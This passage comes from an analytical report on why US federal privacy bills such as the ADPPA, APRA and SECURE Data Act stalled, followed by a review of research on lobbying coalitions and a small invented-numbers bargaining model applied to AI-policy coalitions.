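Brookings' *Will California be the death of national privacy legislation* blames Californians' pride in their law, but they didn't need pride to make this calculation. They were also unusually well placed to act on it. The state sends more members to the House than any other, and one of them was the Speaker. The law had created an agency whose staff had good reason to defend the law, and the campaigners who had won the 2020 vote were still organized. People in states without a privacy law stood to gain more from the bill, but few knew it.

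Pallone and McMorris Rodgers could not just switch to a federal floor that states could exceed, because companies would then have gained a new federal law and exposure to private suits without escaping any stricter state rules. IAPP's *Pelosi opposes proposed American Data Privacy and Protection Act* reported a suggested compromise that would improve some of the bill's protections and let states keep experimenting as technology evolved. But the more freedom states kept, the less businesses gained from the national standard.

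### Cantwell signs on, and the civil rights groups leave

Republicans won control of the House in the 2022 elections, and McMorris Rodgers became chair of the committee. In April 2024 she and Cantwell, the Senate chair who had withheld her support in 2022, announced the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA). Like the 2022 bill, it would have overridden most state privacy laws and let individuals sue. A House subcommittee approved a version on 23 May.

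The agreement won Cantwell's support, but House Republicans strongly opposed its right to sue, according to Akin Gump's *House Lawmakers Pull Comprehensive Privacy Markup*. Cantwell had thought the 2022 version of that right too weak, so it would have been hard to find wording that satisfied both.

On 20 June the committee's leaders released a new draft that cut two parts of the bill. One would have banned uses of personal data that discriminate by race, sex, religion and other characteristics. The other would have let people opt out of algorithmic decisions about their housing, health care or credit. Mondaq's *House GOP Unveils Landmark Comprehensive Privacy Draft Alongside GLBA Proposal* (2026) attributes the revisions to Republican concerns about the bill's breadth and its private right of action.

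The bill lost much of its support from advocates because of the cuts. More than 50 organizations asked the committee to postpone its vote until it restored the "agreed upon" language, according to the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *House Energy and Commerce Leadership Heed Calls from Civil Rights Leaders* (2024). The signers included the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), which had welcomed the 2022 bill. The ban on discrimination had been one of the main reasons civil rights groups accepted an override of state laws in 2022, and without it the override no longer seemed worth accepting.

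The cuts do not seem to have won over the people they were meant to satisfy. House Republican leaders still disliked the draft and reportedly threatened to kill the bill even if the committee approved it, according to Loeb & Loeb's *APRA-cadabra! Hopes for a federal privacy law are disappearing* (2024). Advertising trade groups also objected.

### The canceled session

The committee planned to debate, amend and vote on the bill on 27 June 2024. About five minutes before the start, while members and the public were still entering the room, a Republican staff member announced that the session was canceled. IAPP's *American Privacy Rights Act markup canceled, next US House steps uncertain* reported that Eshoo, one of the two opponents of the 2022 bill, found out along with everyone else.

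Accounts differ on why the session was cancelled. TechTarget's *Data privacy legislation delayed as backlash grows* (2024) credits criticism from civil liberties groups, and the Leadership Conference presented the cancellation as an answer to its request. But Akin Gump attributes the decision to Republicans' opposition to private suits, and Pallone, who had helped write the bill, told CyberScoop it was "outrageous" that Republican leaders had interfered. Republican opposition is the more convincing explanation, because the committee's leaders already had the civil rights groups' letter and were going ahead with the session anyway, whereas Republican leaders could keep the bill off the House floor. The groups' departure still mattered because it gave Democrats little reason to fight for what was left of the bill.

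The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the draft, called the markup's cancellation a chance to improve the wording on preemption and private suits. In *APRA markup cancelation is an opportunity to get privacy right* (2024), its spokesman Jordan Crenshaw pointed to states such as Texas and Virginia, whose approach already covered more than 100 million Americans. Null considers Virginia's law friendly to industry. California's law had made it easier for privacy advocates to refuse a deal, and the Virginia and Texas laws did something similar for business, although companies still had to cope with the differences between states.

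McMorris Rodgers promised to keep trying, but the committee never held the vote. The House had now failed to pass both the ADPPA and the APRA. Cantwell had opposed the ADPPA because she thought its right to sue was too weak. She supported the APRA, but it lost the support of Republican leaders who wanted no right to sue. California's objection to preemption applied to both bills, but by 2024 Republicans ran the House, so the state's Democrats no longer had a Speaker who could act on it.

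### Federal privacy law in late 2026

House Republicans wrote the next bill, the SECURE Data Act, without Democrats. They spent more than a year on it, consulted over 170 organizations, and introduced it in April 2026. The bill would override any state law that "relates to" its provisions, according to National Law Review's *One Nation, One Privacy Law* (2026). Individuals could not sue under it, and companies would have at least 45 days to correct a violation after notice from a regulator, according to Hunton's *House Republicans Introduce Comprehensive Federal Privacy Bill* (2026).

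Business thus got what it wanted on both disputed terms. Null objected that companies could still decide what data they needed by disclosing their purposes in a privacy policy, which is close to existing law. The Republicans offered Democrats neither private lawsuits nor a federal floor that states could exceed, so they had nothing to trade for Democratic votes. The panel split along party lines at a hearing on 3 June, according to StateScoop's *House subcommittee splits on SECURE Data Act that preempts state privacy laws* (2026). The bill was still in committee at the end of August, and experts told Quinlan for *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (2026) that they did not expect Congress to pass a privacy law that year.

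A narrower bill did better. On 29 June the House voted 267 to 117 for the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act, which Pallone had negotiated with Brett Guthrie, the committee's Republican chair. It would extend children's privacy rights to teenagers and ban targeted advertising to minors. It would override only weaker state laws, which CDT called "appropriately narrow", according to Mondaq's *House Advances Bipartisan Kids' Online Safety Bill, But Senate Showdown Looms* (2026). Guthrie accepted this limit for children, though in the same session he sponsored a bill for everyone else that would override stronger state laws too. The House and the Senate bill's sponsors still disagreed about how far companies should answer for harm. The House left out the duty of care in the Senate's own child-safety bill, and that bill's sponsors declared the House version "dead".

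Rijo (2026), in *Democrats win Congress*, thinks the November elections probably ended the prospect of a ceiling for at least two years. Pallone is in line to chair the House committee again and Cantwell the Senate one, which would put the two Democrats who disagreed in 2022 in charge of both committees. Their party now generally treats federal technology rules as a floor. They will still need Republican votes, and some Republicans also want a law. Marsha Blackburn wrote in September, in *Big Tech Is Jeopardizing Your Data Privacy* (2026), that she had been working for a national privacy standard for more than a decade. But a floor would give companies little reason to accept private suits.

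States have continued to legislate without a federal privacy law. Delaware amended its privacy law in 2026 to cover businesses that handle the data of 10,000 consumers, down from 35,000, and restricted the sale of sensitive information, Blank Rome reported. Democrats won several state legislative chambers in November, and *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* (Bracy, 2026) reports the lawyer David Stauss's view that stalled state privacy bills could be reconsidered. If those bills pass, more states will have their own laws to defend when Congress takes up privacy again, and companies will have more state rules they want Congress to override.

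## What studies of lobbying coalitions have measured

The federal privacy bills showed that a coalition can win lawmakers' attention without getting a law passed, and that its members can fall out along the way. Political scientists have studied whether coalitions win attention, pass bills and stay together, but rarely in the same study, and people often quote a finding about one as if it covered the others. Their work compares hundreds or thousands of coalitions rather than following a single bill. Its main weakness is that researchers can't assign allies to bills at random, so they struggle to tell whether broad support helps a bill or gathers around bills that were already doing well.

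### Getting a committee's attention

Most bills die because no committee takes them up. Lorenz (2017), in *Prioritized Interests*, studied which ones committee chairs choose. He used the nonprofit MapLight's records of the public positions organizations took on 4,757 House and Senate bills introduced between 2005 and 2014. For each bill, he counted how many different industries and causes, out of 430 categories, supported it and how many opposed it. Three drug companies count as one category, while a health insurer, a doctors' association and a patients' group count as three. He estimated the chance that a committee would amend the bill or send it to the full chamber, allowing for the sponsor's party, the subject and other influences.

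With other factors at their averages, a bill with about twelve more kinds of supporters than opponents was 9.3 percentage points likelier to get this treatment than a bill with about six more kinds of opponents than supporters. When supporters already outnumbered opponents, Lorenz's estimates imply that another supporter of a kind the bill already had slightly lowered its odds, while one of a new kind raised them by about 2 percent. Campaign money made little difference, and possibly none. The odds would barely have moved if one more industry on the bill's side had given the legal maximum to every member of Congress.

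Lorenz argues that committee chairs have little time and want to spend it on bills that can pass. Each industry or cause that joins a coalition brings ties to different legislators, so a wide range of supporters is an early sign that the bill will get votes.

The sponsor still mattered far more than the coalition's diversity. A majority-party member who sat on the relevant committee had about twelve times the odds of having a bill taken up as a minority-party member who did not. A coalition would have needed about 76 more kinds of supporters to make up that difference through diversity alone. For bills by minority-party sponsors, Lorenz could not distinguish the benefit of diversity from zero. Broad support seems to help a chair choose among the majority's bills, so an AI coalition has reason to find a majority-party sponsor before it adds more kinds of allies.

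MapLight researches bills that make the news or move forward, so committees had approved 21 percent of the bills in its records, compared with 7 percent of all bills. Lorenz expected this selection to understate the benefit of diversity. Lorenz, Furnas and Crosson (2020), in *Large-N bill positions data from MapLight.org*, later advised researchers on how to allow for such gaps. Lorenz also counted everyone on the same side of a bill as one coalition, including groups that may never have spoken to each other. His results can't show whether cooperation helped or whether the allies stayed together afterwards.

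Lorenz turned this work into a journal article and summarized it in LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*. He found that diverse coalitions had more influence on committees when no party controlled all three of the House, the Senate and the presidency. The Congress that meets in January 2027 will also be divided, so a broad alliance may have more influence than it did in 2025 and 2026. But only three of the five Congresses he studied were divided, which is a small number to generalize from.

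Lorenz also compared two Republican priorities from 2017. The bill to replace the Affordable Care Act failed, and its opponents represented a much wider range of interests than its supporters. The tax cut passed although more organizations opposed it than supported it, which Lorenz attributes to the wider range of interests among its supporters. Two bills can't prove that variety matters more than numbers, and Republican senators had other reasons to treat them differently, but the comparison shows why counting the organizations on each side can mislead.

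### Getting the policy a coalition wants

In *When Diversity Works*, Junk (2019) examined whether 122 lobbying coalitions got what they wanted on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Diverse coalitions succeeded significantly more often than uniform ones on issues that attracted many lobbyists, but less often on issues that attracted few.

Junk explains this by the incentives of both politicians and allies. When many groups are watching, politicians worry about the repercussions of a policy that lacks broad support, and allies have more reason to overcome their differences. When few are watching, politicians gain little from broad support, and internal disagreements still hinder the coalition.

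AI policy now attracts many lobbyists, so Junk's result favors broad coalitions on questions such as whether federal law should override state law. On details that few lobbyists follow, such as who may license an auditor, a small group that agrees may do better than a large, divided coalition. Those details can decide how much effect a law has. This extrapolates from European systems, where governments usually control their parliaments more tightly than American presidents control Congress.

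California has unusually good records for studying whether bills pass, because legislative staff list the groups that write to them for or against each bill. Across 33,176 bills proposed between 1997 and 2018, those with more supporters and those with more diverse supporters were more likely to pass both chambers. Coalitions that were both very large and very diverse gained less from each trait. Among the quarter of coalitions whose members had most often taken the same side before, diversity seemed to matter but size did not. These findings are also correlations, and groups may write in large numbers because a bill is already close to passing.

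A bill's content could also explain why bills with broad support succeed more often. Crosson, Furnas and Lorenz placed 1,007 congressional bills, and the existing laws they would have changed, on a common political scale, using cosponsors, votes and interest groups' positions. Moderate proposals advanced more often than partisan ones. A varied set of groups can also support a moderate bill more easily, so some of the effect that Lorenz attributed to the coalition may come from the bill's content. If so, adding a conservative group to a letter supporting a sweeping AI bill would help less than making the bill more moderate.

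Phinney (2017), in *Strange Bedfellows*, studied how weak groups responded to a bill with powerful backers. In the years before the 1996 welfare reform, advocates for poor Americans worked with very different partners to pool resources and to tell legislators that their concerns were widely shared. Phinney argues that such alliances make up for a lack of money. The law still ended the federal guarantee of cash aid to poor families, so for many advocates influence meant changing parts of a law they disliked. The study covers one law in one period, and groups chose their partners selectively.

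According to Lorenz, Phinney found that diverse coalitions are more likely to form when an issue gets wide attention, when a bill's effects are uncertain, and when the contest is close enough for one more ally to tip it. Each of these conditions can also affect what happens to a bill, whatever coalition supports it. Lorenz controlled for attention and competition but had no good measure of uncertainty, which is probably the condition that best fits AI.

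Coalitions can also win by shaping the rules that agencies write after a law passes. Maraam Dwidar spent seven years tracking more than 20,000 organizations and 1,700 coalitions that campaigned for social, racial and economic justice. In Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Power to the Partners*, she concluded that coalitions succeeded systematically only if their members had varied backgrounds and specialties and their structure helped them learn and adapt. She had earlier found that organizationally diverse coalitions changed federal rules, according to Niskanen Center's *How bureaucrats make good policy*. Her work matters for bills such as the FRONTIER Act, which would leave much to the Commerce Department, because members who leave a coalition when a bill passes would miss the rulemaking.

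Broad alliances may be getting harder to build. In *Counterproductive interest group polarization* (Grossmann 2025), Jesse Crosson said that American groups increasingly take positions outside their expertise to show solidarity with one party's allies. A union or a gun-rights group that does this has less to offer legislators of the other party on any issue.

### How large a winning coalition should be

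The political scientist William Riker argued in *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962) that rational players would stop recruiting allies once they had enough to win. Suppose five legislators are dividing $120 million of spending by majority vote. If four of them form a coalition and split the money equally, each gets $30 million. If three of them then drop the fourth, each gets $40 million, so larger coalitions tend to shrink to the smallest size that can still win.

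Riker's argument requires that winners take a fixed prize from losers, that members can compensate each other, and that everyone knows how many votes are needed. He accepted that people who are unsure of the count will recruit extra members as insurance.

The theory fits some of the coalitions in this history better than others. The US Climate Action Partnership was dividing pollution permits, and every permit for coal was one that refiners could not have. The alliance against the moratorium had nothing to divide, because a musician's protection under state law did not shrink when a union kept its own, so an extra member took almost nothing from the others. Blocking coalitions can therefore grow very large, while coalitions writing a law have a reason to drop whoever asks for most. In the Senate, the 60-vote rule limits how many members they can drop, since the smallest coalition that can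 win there usually needs members of both parties.

Lorenz found that extra supporters of the same kind do not help a bill. This is compatible with Riker's theory but does not confirm it, because Lorenz counted organizations and Riker was writing about the players whose support decides the outcome.

### Staying together

Far less research examines how long coalitions last. *Lobbying coalitions and their determinants*, a systematic review, cites one group of studies on why organizations join coalitions and another on whether joint lobbying works, but neither question covers what happens to the allies after the vote.

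In *Coalitions of Contention*, Levi and Murphy (2006) studied the 1999 protests against the World Trade Organization in Seattle, where unions, environmentalists and other groups tried to work together. They focused on what they call event coalitions, which form around a single protest, rather than alliances that members mean to keep up. They also examined failed attempts, which most research leaves out because coalitions that never form leave few records. They found that common interests and a shared way of describing the problem were necessary but not enough, and that groups also have to keep managing conflicts among themselves.

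The Seattle protest was a single event, and protesters don't need to agree on a text. But the alliance against the moratorium was much like an event coalition, with a date, a target and a common complaint about Big Tech. Its success in July 2025 was therefore poor evidence that the same groups could run a long campaign for a particular law.

Heaney and Leifeld argue in *Contributions by Interest Groups to Lobbying Coalitions* that groups may contribute more to a coalition with allies in both parties if they see that bipartisan support as a sign that it will succeed. By that reasoning, members who joined because of the bipartisan support have less reason to keep contributing once the coalition's prospects fade.

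The duration of coalition governments is easier to measure than that of lobbying coalitions, because everyone can see when a government falls. *Working through the issues* (Greene, 2016) proposed that parties with broad platforms give a government more room to bargain, while parties devoted to a few issues make its ideological disputes worse. The difference begins to matter after the partners have used up their easy compromises. Applied to AI, this suggests that a union with interests in wages, training and layoffs can give ground on one to gain on another, while a group that cares only about catastrophic risk cannot. The comparison is loose, because parties in government share out ministries and face an election if they split, while an advocacy group can leave an alliance by not signing the next letter.

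In his advocacy coalition framework, Paul Sabatier predicted that when a dispute concerns core beliefs, the lineup of allies and opponents will stay much the same for about a decade. Scholars still disagree about whether allies need to share core beliefs.

Keith Dowding considers most of the framework's hypotheses relatively trivial and finds little empirical confirmation of them. He tests a hypothesis by asking whether anyone would believe the opposite. The framework's claim that people give up secondary beliefs before core ones does badly on this test. If researchers label a belief "core" because people refused to abandon it, the prediction can't fail. To test it, they would have to record, before a dispute, which beliefs each group calls essential and then see which ones it gave up.

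Nobody seems to have done this for AI policy, where the present camps are only a few years old. Cases picked afterwards, such as the split in the Electronic Frontier Foundation, are no substitute, because it is easy to find one that fits a given conclusion.

In *Teaming up with strangers?*, Junk and Aizenberg describe earlier research on the choice to cooperate as a series of correlational studies. They instead used a survey experiment to study the choice of partners. Experiments can separate a partner's appeal from the circumstances in which groups usually meet. But survey respondents don't face the consequences of a real alliance, such as angering their group's donors.

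### What researchers have counted in AI lobbying

Researchers have measured the growth of AI lobbying much better than its results. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) examined five years of federal disclosures that mention AI, data centers or autonomous vehicles, and found that the vast majority of the lobbyists represented corporate interests. By the group's count, AI would have ranked fourth among lobbying topics in 2025, behind the federal budget, taxes and health care, and more lobbyists worked on it than on defense or energy, as Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026) reported. Public Citizen campaigns for AI regulation, but the disclosures it used are public.

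The digital industry's lobbying budget in Europe rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025). Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate influence, took the figures from the EU's transparency register.

These totals don't show who won. They count a lobbyist seeking permits for a data center the same as one fighting an audit requirement. Lorenz rejected federal disclosures because they normally omit which side a client took. The MapLight records he used instead end in 2018, before any of the AI bills in this history. Repeating his test on those bills would require collecting the positions that companies, unions and safety groups took on them.

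Researchers from Edinburgh, Dublin, Delft and Carnegie Mellon analyzed 100 news stories published around major international AI events and identified 27 patterns by which companies bend regulation to their own interests, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. They found that AI companies use techniques similar to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. But news stories are more likely to cover conduct that reporters can see, and a list of techniques does not show how often they work or whether a broad alliance can defeat them.

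### A bargain in invented numbers

None of this research explains why groups sometimes refuse a deal they would gain from. A small example with invented numbers can show why.

Congress offers a fixed bill that is worth 2 to safety groups. Accepting it would anger their allies, a loss of 1, so the deal is worth 1 to them overall. If they refuse, a better bill worth 4 has probability *p* of passing next year, and it would not anger their allies. If it doesn't pass, they get nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 4*p* on average, so they should wait if *p* is greater than 1/4.

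If industry adds a concession worth 1 to the safety groups, such as stronger audits, accepting is worth 2 + 1 − 1 = 2, and they should wait only if *p* exceeds 1/2. Groups that put the chance of the better bill at 40 percent would refuse the original offer and accept the improved one. Sponsors could get the same result by leaving the groups' own state laws in place, if that removed the cost of 1. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors did something like this when they narrowed the June draft.

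Companies have to find a concession worth making. Suppose the original bill would benefit them by 2, next year's better bill would harm them by 2, and any concession harms them as much as it helps the safety groups. If both sides put the chance of the better bill at 40 percent, companies that refuse a deal give up the benefit of 2 and expect to lose another 0.8, so they would concede up to 2.8. Safety groups need only 0.6, which leaves a wide range of concessions both sides would accept.

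No deal is possible if each side is confident of getting the outcome it prefers. Safety groups that expect the better bill with 90 percent probability would demand a concession of at least 2.6, while companies that give that bill a 10 percent chance would offer no more than 2.2. With these values, the two sides could always find a deal if they shared a forecast, whatever it was. Here their different forecasts prevent one, as Leicht feared would happen between the two AI camps.

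A shared forecast may not be enough, because no Congress can bind the next one. A later majority could repeal the audits and keep the rest of the bill, or keep the whole law but refuse to fund its enforcement. If safety groups think the concession has a 50% chance of surviving, it is worth 0.5 to them instead of 1.

| Chance of a better bill next year | Value of waiting | Accepting the original bill | Accepting with the concession | Accepting if the concession has an even chance of surviving |
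|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 40% | 1.6 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 60% | 2.4 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |

Safety groups should accept any of these offers at 20 percent and refuse them all at 60 percent. At 40 percent, they should accept the concession only if they trust it to last. If they refuse because they don't trust it, both sides lose a deal they prefer to waiting. Industry can't prevent this with a promise, because it doesn't control the next Congress.

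Companies could offer more. A concession of 1.2 with a 50% chance of surviving has an expected value of 0.6, just enough to make accepting as good as waiting. But a larger concession also gives companies more reason to lobby for repeal later. If doubling the concession halved its chance of surviving, safety groups would gain nothing from the larger offer.

Drafters can reduce the problem by linking the two halves of a bargain, so that the override of state laws ends if Congress repeals the safety rules or stops funding them. A later Congress could remove the link too, but only openly and usually with 60 votes in the Senate. An expiry date on the override limits how long safety groups can be stuck with a deal that has gone bad, but it also makes the deal worth less to companies, which already have reason to doubt that any override would last.
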